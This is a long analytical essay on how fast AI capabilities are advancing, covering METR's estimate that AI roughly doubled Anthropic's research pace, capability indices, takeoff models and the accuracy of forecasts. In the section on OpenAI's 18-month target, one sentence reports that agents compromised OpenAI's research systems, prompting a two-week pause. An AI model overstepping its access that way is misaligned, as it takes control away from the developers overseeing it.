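The main limit is the budget. A company can quickly raise reinforcement learning from a small share of its training costs to a large one, but the share can't exceed 100%.

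#### Longer running time

Developers also let models spend longer on each task, writing out more reasoning, testing answers and trying again. Epoch AI can't separate the effects of longer running time and reinforcement learning, because developers increased both within the same few months.

AI use is still growing fast. In October 2026, for example, OpenAI's researchers sharply increased how much computing their agents used. Falling costs are helping use grow. Stewart (2026) writes in *The Epoch Brief* that the price of a given level of AI performance is dropping faster than prices did for any earlier transformative technology.

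If a model runs long enough, it costs more than paying a person to do the same work. More time also doesn't help once the model stops producing useful ideas, as happened with METR's agents in the NanoGPT contest.

### What the Epoch Capabilities Index shows

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) can show whether all this adds up to faster progress. It gives each model a capability, c, and each benchmark a difficulty, d, and a slope, a. In its simplest form, ignoring lucky guesses, the formula is

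expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(c − d)))

A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The slope determines how quickly scores rise from there.

Models that have taken more than one test make it possible to compare the tests' difficulty. If model A scores 50% on an easy test and 12% on a hard one, and both slopes are 1, then by the formula the hard test is two units more difficult. If model B scores 50% on the hard test, it is two units more capable than A, even if B never took the easy test. Epoch AI fits all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together (the original study included about 200 models), then rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

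Since November 2026, Epoch AI has used a Bayesian method, which gives a range of plausible scores for each model and the probability that one model is better than another. For example, according to Bogaart and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra is 72% likely to be more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and 99% likely to be more capable than Claude Fable 5.1.

The index began rising faster in 2024. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, puts the change in early 2024 and says progress became about twice as fast. Epoch AI links the acceleration to the arrival of reasoning models later that year.

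The case for a second change in 2026 is weaker because it rests on one model. On 9 November, Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, five points above GPT-6 Astra and above the trend for earlier reasoning models. (Astra's score is now 169, not the 166 quoted earlier, because estimates can shift when Epoch AI updates the index.)

A rough calculation suggests the pace has been fairly steady. The record rose by about 20 points in the 14 months between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, or 17 a year. It then rose by 24 points in the 15 months to Fable 5.2, or 19 a year. In simulations, Ho and colleagues could reliably detect a doubling of the pace within two to three months. If the whole industry's pace had doubled in late 2025, the change should be visible in the index by now.

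### Why progress might slow

The rise of reinforcement learning may have given AI a one-time boost. Suppose a company's training budget grows 2.5-fold a year, and the company raises the share spent on reinforcement learning from 1% to 50% over two years. Its spending on reinforcement learning grows more than 300-fold. If the share then stays at 50%, that spending grows only about sixfold over the next two years.

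If each doubling of spending on reinforcement learning improves a model by the same amount, the contribution of reinforcement learning would fall by about two-thirds, even with the total budget growing as fast as before. Companies mostly keep secret what share of their budgets goes to reinforcement learning, so outsiders can't tell how close the companies are to this drop.

*METR Time Horizons* raised the possibility that the fast pace would slow significantly in 2026 or 2027. So far it hasn't. In November 2026 METR's doubling time was still about 3.6 months, and OpenAI had started to make large gains in pretraining again.

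#### Money, chips and power around 2030

Growth in computing power can't continue at its current rate for long either. At 2.5-fold a year, the capacity added each quarter would be 39 times as large after four years. In spring 2026, Todd noted in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the price of computing had historically fallen by about 30% a year but had just risen by 30% in four months. Each quarter's added capacity would cost about nine times as much after four years if prices fell at the historical rate, and 39 times as much if they stopped falling.

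Money doesn't seem to be the tightest limit on progress yet. Todd calculated that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. Revenue was growing faster than computing capacity. Anthropic's revenue was growing even faster than the combined total, but Todd doubted this could continue because there wasn't enough computing power to serve the customers.

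Electricity supply is harder to expand quickly because power stations and grid connections can take years to build. Even if new chips did 40% more work per unit of energy each year, the power needed for each quarter's new capacity would grow about tenfold in four years. 80,000 Hours expects these pressures to slow progress around 2030.

If computing power stopped growing, that alone wouldn't stop progress. If algorithms supply two-thirds of the growth in effective compute and keep improving at the same rate, the doubling time would lengthen from 3.6 months to about 5.4. Going from hour-long to month-long tasks would then take about 40 months instead of 27. The slowdown would probably be worse than this, because researchers would have less computing power for experiments than they had expected.

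AI should be able to complete month-long tasks on METR's tests well before 2030, so a slowdown around then would mainly affect year-long tasks and reliability in real jobs.

### AI that speeds up AI research

The main reason to expect faster progress is that AI now does part of the work of improving AI. AI R&D acceleration is how many times faster AI progress becomes because of AI's own contribution. If better AI speeds up research, and that research produces better AI, each step toward advanced capability could take less time than the last.

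The most detailed outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR carried out the assessment. The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews, and reviewed data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

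METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

| METR's estimate | Pace compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Overall judgement | About 2 times, plausibly 1.3 to 3 |
| Anthropic's models on Anthropic's index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
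| The same data, analysed in other ways | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

The 1.9 comes from Anthropic's own version of the ECI. According to Bot Mutiny, the figure for all developers could be lower for at least two reasons. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

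METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, while other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Lifland and colleagues convert this into a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI, which matches 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8 ≈ 1.7).

Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training computation didn't explain the acceleration, and that it found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

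Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, saying it wanted to protect information that could help other developers. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the redactions include the analysis of bottlenecks. METR also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so the full version might not settle the matter.

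Anthropic's view was close to METR's. In August 2026 it said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the document put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

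#### Can faster coding double the pace?

Most of AI's visible contribution to research is in writing code, which seems unlikely to double the pace of research because coding is only part of the work. Suppose researchers spend half their time coding and the other half choosing experiments, interpreting results and talking to colleagues. If AI made coding instantaneous and changed nothing else, they would finish the same work in half the time, so their output would at most double. If AI made coding five times as fast, their output would rise by only two-thirds.

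Progress also depends on more than researchers' time. Cotra estimates how much faster researchers would have to work to double the overall rate of progress. Training runs grow at their own rate, so algorithms would have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, researchers' speed has to rise by the square of the desired gain in algorithms. Allowing for uncertainty about the size of the acceleration, Cotra estimates that researchers must work four to nine times as fast.

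In the coding example, even instantaneous coding would only double researchers' speed. Under the same assumptions, algorithms would then improve about 1.4 times as fast (the square root of 2), and AI progress as a whole would be 1.2 to 1.3 times as fast. If METR's estimate is right, AI must be helping with much more than coding.

Cotra thinks the speed-up that researchers need today may be about tenfold, because faster progress uses up easy ideas sooner. Anthropic staff informally report a 12-fold gain from internal models, which fits that estimate. But Todd cites a METR study in which software engineers greatly overestimated how much AI helped them. When Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in the spring, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated the true gain at about 1.6-fold. Todd calculated that a 1.6-fold gain would speed up overall progress only 1.2-fold.

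The coding argument also has a weakness, because it assumes that researchers do the same mix of work as before. If writing code takes almost no effort, they can choose projects that need a lot of it, such as running many small experiments automatically instead of thinking hard about which one to run. Their output could then more than double even if AI only wrote code, though they would soon need more computing power for the experiments.

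#### One larger model, or a late start?

Some of the apparent acceleration may come from a single large step. Claude Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, so Todd suggested it might be about five times larger. On Anthropic's index, it represented about six months of progress in two months. A one-off gain like that would bring the advanced threshold about four months closer but wouldn't speed up later doublings.

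dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart to test this idea. A jump at Mythos fitted the data quite well, but only with a trend that was also 1.63 times as steep afterwards. Mowshowitz notes that a jump alone could explain the scores of Anthropic's public models but not those of the unreleased models that METR included. So this reading reduces the estimated acceleration without removing it.

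Another explanation is that Anthropic started using reinforcement learning on a large scale later than OpenAI did. The blogger nostalgebraist argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, that each company's pace of progress has roughly doubled only once. OpenAI's doubled in 2024, when few people credited coding agents for the speedup, and Anthropic's doubled in late 2025. On this view, the second speedup in the industry's records reflects Anthropic overtaking OpenAI rather than a second doubling of the industry's pace.

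The idea that Anthropic was catching up on reinforcement learning fits the public data well, including METR's lower figure for all developers and the fairly steady pace of the ECI. It doesn't explain why METR, after seeing the private evidence, attributed most of the current acceleration to AI. If Anthropic was catching up, its progress should continue at the new rate or slow down, but if AI is driving the acceleration, Anthropic's progress should keep accelerating as its models improve.

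#### What pretraining loss adds

In late November 2026 OpenAI published a different kind of evidence. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed tracking how well models predict text after pretraining. The usual measure is the loss:

loss = −average of log(probability the model gave to the actual next piece of text)

A lower loss means better predictions. Loss is also called log-perplexity, where perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing between.

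*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analyses the loss of 13 OpenAI models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and then by about 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast. The speed-up ranges from four to ten times, depending on how METR fits the trend.

In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) offers an ordinary explanation for this apparent acceleration, which is far bigger than the one at Anthropic. According to gw, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem around March 2026 and applied two years of research at once. At METR's two rates, the loss fell by a total of about 0.16 over the two slow years and the following nine months. The average rate over that whole period is less than three times the earlier rate, which the stall had held down.

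The measurement could also be flawed. OpenAI acknowledges that the sample of code is small, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the results may not account for a change in how OpenAI's models split text into pieces.

Even a real fall in loss doesn't translate directly into an ability to do longer tasks. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026), Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve and warned that loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning. Techkoll's Swedish news article *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that large-scale reinforcement learning had greatly improved Anthropic's models while hardly changing their loss. Like OpenAI's, Anthropic's loss seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though the change is less clear.

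Neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index accelerated when OpenAI's loss began falling faster. According to Techkoll, three METR researchers suggested a possible reason on 5 December. OpenAI's earlier models may have improved mainly by making better use of extra output, such as longer reasoning, which would have raised their benchmark scores while barely changing their loss. If later models improved more in pretraining and less in their use of extra output, the loss would fall faster without a matching change in the scores. METR presents this as a hypothesis in a note that had less review than its full reports.

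The loss data are good evidence that OpenAI's pretraining improved quickly in 2026, but weak evidence that the transition to longer tasks has become seven times faster, or even twice as fast.

### Models of the interval itself

Some researchers estimate how long the transition should take by modeling the inputs to AI progress rather than extending a trend. The best-known example is Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*. Davidson's median estimate was that AI would take about three years to go from being able to perform 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, to 100%. He gave roughly a one in four chance that it would take less than one year.

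The model starts with a guess about how much more effective compute it takes to train the second AI than the first. Davidson's central guess was about 10,000 times as much. It then estimates how quickly more spending, better chips and better algorithms will close that gap, allowing for progress to speed up as AI takes over more of the research.

Without that feedback, the calculation is simple:

interval in years = log(gap) ÷ log(yearly growth in effective compute)

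With a 10,000-fold gap and the 15-fold yearly growth calculated above, the interval is 3.4 years. It would be 1.7 years if progress were twice as fast, or if the gap were only 100-fold. The size of the gap is the weakest part of the model, because nobody can measure it until AI reaches advanced capability.

Davidson has more recently studied whether AI could keep accelerating through better software, without more chips. Lifland and colleagues report that a newer, very simple model of Davidson's gives about a year until superintelligence if such a feedback loop takes hold. That figure isn't an update of the three-year median, because it uses different start and end points and assumes that the loop works.

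One objection to the loop is that some algorithms bring large gains only in large training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a made-up example of a design that improves efficiency 1.1-fold in a small run and fourfold in a run 100,000 times larger. Part of the apparent progress in software would then come from more computing power, and would disappear if the supply of chips stopped growing. Davidson accepts the objection but expects the effect to be small, because companies probably measure their progress every few months, and training runs don't grow enough in that time to distort the results much.

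#### When each doubling takes less time

Whether such a loop accelerates depends on how quickly ideas become harder to find. Suppose AI does all the research, so doubling software quality doubles research speed. Let r be the number of times software quality doubles when total research effort doubles. Each doubling of software quality then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. If r is 1, faster research exactly offsets the growing difficulty, so the pace is constant. If r is 1.18, each doubling takes about 10% less time than the one before. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the one before.

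The same arithmetic works for time horizons. Going from one hour to a working month takes 7.4 doublings, or about 30 months if each doubling takes four months. If the most recent doubling took four months and each new one takes 10% less time than the one before, the next takes 3.6 months, the one after that 3.2, and the whole transition about 20 months.

| Change in doubling time with each doubling | One hour to one working month |
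|---|---|
| 20% shorter | 13 months |
| 10% shorter | 20 months |
| 5% shorter | 24 months |
| No change | 30 months |
| 5% longer | 37 months |
| 10% longer | 45 months |

The 10% pattern can't continue forever. Infinitely many doublings would fit into 36 months, so something would have to slow the process down first.

Another argument is that horizons should accelerate even without faster research. Todd reports that many people expect an AI that has learned to plan and correct its mistakes over several weeks to manage several months as well. A commenter on Todd's post replied that a junior programmer who can build a major feature in a few weeks can't necessarily plan and lead a project that lasts years.

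So far, horizons have doubled faster over time. Each doubling took about 5.6 months on average between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and about 3.6 months between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-6 Astra. These averages are consistent with each doubling taking about 9% less time than the one before. But a single speed-up in 2024, when reasoning models arrived, would produce much the same averages, and in that case there is no reason to expect the doubling time to keep shrinking.

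The next few results may not settle the question either. If the doubling time stays at 3.6 months, the next two doublings will take a little over seven months. If it shrinks by 10% with each doubling, they will take about six months. METR's confidence intervals are too wide for a one-month difference to be detectable.

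## What do forecasters expect, and how accurate have they been?

Most AI forecasts give a date for a single milestone. A few give dates for two levels of capability, and the time between those dates is a forecast of the transition time. The forecasts from 2026 imply transitions of a few months to about twenty years, partly because they refer to such different levels.

### OpenAI's target of 18 months

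OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated "research intern" in September 2026, and it hopes to have an automated AI researcher 18 months later, by March 2028 (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*). When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced both target dates in October 2025, he warned that the company might miss them.

The intern only has to carry out well-defined tasks people assign it, some of which would take a researcher a few days. The automated researcher has to make progress on deep learning and alignment (getting AI to behave as its developers intend), under human supervision, so that it helps improve later systems. Neither description includes a success rate or a fixed set of tasks, so outsiders can't check whether OpenAI has built either system.

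Much of OpenAI's evidence for the first milestone is about how heavily its staff use agents. Before June 2026, the agents ran for less total time than the research staff worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. These figures measure activity, which OpenAI expects to grow faster than overall progress.

Going from intern to researcher requires a different kind of work as well as longer tasks. OpenAI sorted its agents' output into stages of research, from deciding what to work on to communicating the results. Use grew in every category between January and August, but high-level planning was still a minimal share of the total. People still set the priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. At the recent doubling time of 3.6 months, task length would grow from three days to four or five working months by March 2028, so the date is plausible based on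 length alone. But that trend doesn't measure how well AI can choose projects.

Safety problems could also delay the second milestone. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary industry-wide slowdown around the time OpenAI announced the intern. The company had already paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks that summer, after agents compromised its research systems.

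A partial restriction may delay research less than it seems to. In August, OpenAI limited where staff could run its Astra model, and the computing power they used for models of that class fell by 59% in a week. They shifted about 85% of the lost use to other models.

### The AI Futures Project: superhuman research in 2027

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, expects faster progress. Its update of 10 November 2026, by Lifland and colleagues, forecasts when AI will reach two advanced levels of capability. A Superhuman AI Researcher would be worth more to a company than the world's best human researchers working without AI. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI, or TED-AI, would be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work.

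All the forecasters in the group now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027, and they give a 35–65% chance of a TED-AI before 2028, assuming nobody deliberately slows AI development by much. The group used several methods to estimate when the Superhuman AI Researcher will arrive.

| Method | Predicted date |
|---|---|
| Extend recent growth in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing and judging experiments | July or September 2027 |
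| Extend staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speed-up per point on the ECI | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's very simple model of AI improving its own software | Some time in 2027 |
| The group's full model, keeping only simulations that match METR's estimate for November 2026 | February 2027 |

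The first three methods leave out any further speed-up from AI's help with research, which would make the dates earlier. But staff may exaggerate how much AI helps them, so mid-2028 could be too early.

The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them rely on Anthropic's data or on METR's assessment of the company. If METR overestimated how much AI contributed to Anthropic's progress, several of these dates would be too early. The full model's dates are also sensitive to recent history, and they moved later when the group also required the model to have AI speeding up progress 1.2-fold in May 2026.

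#### What the earlier model got wrong

The 1.7-fold acceleration that the group inferred from METR's assessment was a surprise. Less than three months earlier, the chance of an acceleration that large by November was below 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the group's model, the most aggressive one. At the time, Kokotajlo thought a Superhuman AI Researcher had a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

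Lifland and colleagues looked for the mistake but reached no firm conclusion. One of their main suspicions is that it lies in how the model treats AI that is close to fully automating coding. That would fit the model's history. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put full coding automation three to five years later than the group's previous model had, in large part because the group expected AI to speed up research less before that point. If METR is right, that revision went in the wrong direction.

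By August 2026, the AI Futures Project had also acknowledged "huge weaknesses" in its model's use of METR's time horizons to predict when coding would be automated. Nobody knows how long a horizon AI would need to replace a company's software engineers, or whether any horizon would be enough. People also disagree strongly about whether horizons will grow faster than exponentially, and the answer can change the predicted date enormously. One alternative the group considered was measuring how much AI speeds up software engineers.

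#### Two less confident views

Some people who also expect rapid progress think the November update's timeline is too short. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at not far under 50%. Mowshowitz would be surprised but not shocked if, without a deliberate slowdown, nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

Changing one assumption about judgement makes a larger difference. In *AI Takeoff*, ronbodkin (2026) adapts the group's model by splitting research taste into two skills. One is predicting whether an improvement found in a small experiment will carry over to a large training run. Developers can check this fairly quickly, so AI can practise it. The other is predicting whether a better score on some measure will produce anything of real value, which is much harder to check.

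If AI improves rapidly at both skills, as assumed in the original model, ronbodkin's version predicts a TED-AI in June 2027. If AI improves at the second skill only a sixth as fast, the predicted date moves to February 2029. The slower rate is an assumption, but there is hardly any data on the actual rate, and the choice of rate can move the forecast by 20 months.

### The expert panel: 2050

The other end of the range comes from a regular survey of AI experts, superforecasters (people with unusually good records of predicting world events) and the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results of a round held between 20 April and 11 May.

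The panel's advanced milestone is a commercially available AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must do so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each job and cost at most five times as much as a person. The question was when more than half of the panel would agree that such an AI exists.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100. If it does, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median date of 2047.

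The 2050 figure leaves out the one-in-five chance that the milestone doesn't arrive this century. If we include it, the experts' numbers imply about a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, which puts even odds in the late 2050s. This calculation is rough because it multiplies medians that may come from different people.

The panel also forecast when AI would reach a simpler level, completing eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time. The median was 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public. The gap between the medians for the two levels is therefore 20 years for experts and 19 for superforecasters. OpenAI's target is 18 months, but for a different pair of levels.

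The median expert date for eight-hour tasks, 2030, already looks too late. When the survey opened, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. That would be one doubling about every seven months, the same as METR's original trend. Going from 3.4 hours to eight takes only 1.2 more doublings, so the two medians imply that progress will slow abruptly at the start of 2027, to well over two years per doubling.

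On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. If the horizon doubled every seven months, it would reach eight hours in under ten months.

### How much of the gap is definition?

The forecasts of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 and the panel's AGI in 2050 could in principle both be right, because AI could master one job decades before it masters the rest. The first system could replace the researchers at one company, while the second has to beat strong professionals in every office occupation and be sold at a reasonable price.

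The TED-AI forecast is a fairer comparison because it also covers all white-collar work. A TED-AI is harder to achieve than the panel's AGI in one respect, since it has to beat the top experts instead of a 90th-percentile professional. But the panel's other conditions would delay the date of its AGI. A company might have the system before selling it, the system might be too expensive at first, and the panel might take time to agree.

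If the first delay lasts one year, the second two and the third three, a TED-AI at the end of 2027 would satisfy the panel at the end of 2033, about 16 years before the expert median. These lengths are guesses, but doubling all of them would still leave a gap of about a decade.

The date of the survey explains a little more. The panel answered before AI solved several famous maths problems and before METR's assessment of Anthropic, which helped to move Kokotajlo's forecast forward by a year or more. The panel could also allow for a deliberate slowdown, such as an international pause, which would make the 2050 date more likely without contradicting the AI Futures Project.

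I think most of the remaining gap is real disagreement about how AI will develop. The slow progress in judgement that ronbodkin describes adds less than two years, so it can't explain much of the gap by itself. The panel's experts presumably also doubt that automated AI research would quickly produce AI that can do everything else. METR (2025) ran a pilot survey on this question with eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters. METR ran it because even people who accept the same measurements of AI's research skills disagree about what would follow. Some expect automated research to transform the economy, and others are sceptical that it would.

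### Forecasts that were too slow

Past forecasts give some idea of which side to trust. Since 2025, most of the mistakes have been in the same direction.

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year, up from a measured high of around five hours at the time. She gave a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. The trend since 2019 implied slightly under 20 hours by December, but Cotra chose a higher median in case growth had sped up.

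By 5 March, Cotra had abandoned the prediction. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had a horizon of about 12 hours. METR had 19 software tasks that it estimated would take people more than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time. Cotra no longer found it plausible that AI would fail half of 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress. She now guessed that the horizon would be more than 100 hours by then.

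GPT-6 Astra reached about 40 hours in September, hitting the upper end of the January range more than three months early. The revised guess may turn out slightly too high, since one more doubling after September would bring the record to about 80 hours at the end of the year. However, METR's measurements are too imprecise to distinguish 80 hours from 100.

Cotra also suggested why the later steps could go faster than the trend. A one-hour debugging task is almost impossible to divide among several people, but teams routinely divide year-long projects into smaller pieces. If such a project is really a collection of tasks that each take a few weeks, AI that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might be able to make steady progress on projects of any size. Cotra doubted this would fully work, because dividing up a six-month project well enough might itself be a two-month task.

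#### Todd's scorecard

The widest recent review is *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), by Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours. Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, while the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. The table includes several of Todd's examples and a 2022 tournament forecast that the Forecasting Research Institute (2025) checked after AI won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

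| Forecast | Forecasters | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold by 2025: 2.3% chance | Superforecasters | July 2025 |
| Olympiad gold by 2025: 8.6% chance | Experts | July 2025 |
| AI solves a maths problem as famous as the Millennium problems in about 2054 | Over 1,000 AI researchers | September 2026 |
| 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 | Todd | 94% by September 2026 |
| 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | Todd | 53% by the end of 2025 |
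| 80% time horizon of 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Most of the panel | April 2026 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic earning $90 billion a year by the end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd was more optimistic about FrontierMath than most panel members but still expected AI to take until 2030 to reach 97%. He gave AI only a 7% chance of solving a famous open problem by the end of 2027. He had expected a bigger gap between answering hard questions with known answers and having new ideas.

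Two of Todd's mistakes probably affected other forecasters too. In early 2025, it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so Todd often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new trend continued. He also underestimated small gains on tests where scores were still low. Scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve, on which going from 2% to 4% is about as big an improvement as going from 10% to 20%. A forecaster who sees a gain of two percentage points and expects two more the next year will therefore predict far too low a score.

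Todd chose which forecasts to score, including his own, so they aren't a random sample. But AI's ability to forecast has also grown quickly. The median superforecaster on the panel expected AI to beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, a test of predictions about real events, by 2028. According to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, the median expert expected 2030 and the public 2033. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best models had probably matched superforecasters.

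Good Judgment, a company that works with superforecasters, disputes that result in *Not So Fast*. It objects that the human scores come from a single exercise in 2024 and that the statistical adjustment for later questions gets less reliable every month. This is a good reason to doubt that AI equals the superforecasters of 2026. It matters less for judging the panel's accuracy, because the panel's forecast was also about the 2024 baseline. However, AI hasn't clearly met that milestone yet, because it requires beating the superforecasters, not just matching them.

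### Forecasts that were too fast

Some detailed forecasts have been too optimistic. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) predicted that coding agents would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best score as of that November was 81%.

The scenario's other numbers for 2025 were also too high on average. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that progress had been about 65% as fast as the scenario depicted. They later raised the figure to roughly 75% as more data came in. In the scenario, AI goes from full coding automation to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of that pace, this transition would run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

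Progress can fall behind the scenario without the forecasters' overall forecast being too fast, because the scenario used 2027, the year they considered most likely for AGI, and their median dates were later. A long tail of possible late dates can put the median years after the most likely year. The scenario was too slow on revenue, with the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning about $65 billion.

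Company leaders were the main exception to the general pattern. Todd's rule of thumb is that things they expected within six months took between six and 18 months. That would still be a fairly good record, but many of their forecasts are vague and therefore hard to score.

In his best-known early forecast, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in August 2023 that AI might seem "basically like a generally well educated human" in two or three years. His test was talking to the model for an hour or so, and he said only that AI could reach that level by then. By August 2026, models could discuss almost any subject for an hour, so I would count the forecast as roughly correct on its own terms, though people sometimes treat it as a failed prediction of AGI. It would have been wrong as a prediction that AI could do an educated person's job, since none of the models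 in Epoch AI's trials that autumn met the standard for its staff.

Anthropic made a bolder forecast, predicting "powerful AI" by early 2027. Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* describes such a system as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* points out that the company's descriptions leave important parts of the definition unclear, so people may disagree about whether the forecast came true even after the deadline.

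Older forecasts don't show the recent tendency to underestimate AI progress. A 2021 analysis of 64 AI questions on the forecasting site Metaculus, cited by Open Philanthropy (2023), found weak evidence that forecasters had expected faster progress than actually occurred.

### How much should we correct for past mistakes?

The recent forecasting record supports moving most forecasts of AI test results earlier, but it's less clear by how much, because the errors aren't independent. AI did better than expected on the Olympiad, FrontierMath and METR's tasks largely because reasoning models worked so well and kept improving. Someone who doubted these models in early 2025 would have been wrong about all three, so the many forecasting errors since then may amount to only one or two separate pieces of evidence.

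The errors also varied widely in size. AI came close to the FrontierMath score Todd forecast for 2030 more than three years early, but company revenue passed the superforecasters' figure only about five months early.

The AI Futures Project's forecasts show how a correction can go wrong. In December 2025, the group's new model moved the forecast date for coding automation several years later. In April 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues began to reverse the change, partly because they had cut their estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5. In November the group moved its dates earlier again. Anyone who concluded from *AI 2027*'s missed targets for 2025 that the group was always too optimistic would have made the same mistake the group made in December.

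Forecasters have been much more accurate about the wider economy. Most correctly expected AI to have no large effect on economic growth or employment by now. The panel's 2050 date depends on AI's ability in every office occupation, not just on test scores, so forecasters' errors about mathematics and software are only partial evidence that this date is too late. Those errors are much stronger evidence against the panel's 2030 date for eight-hour software tasks.
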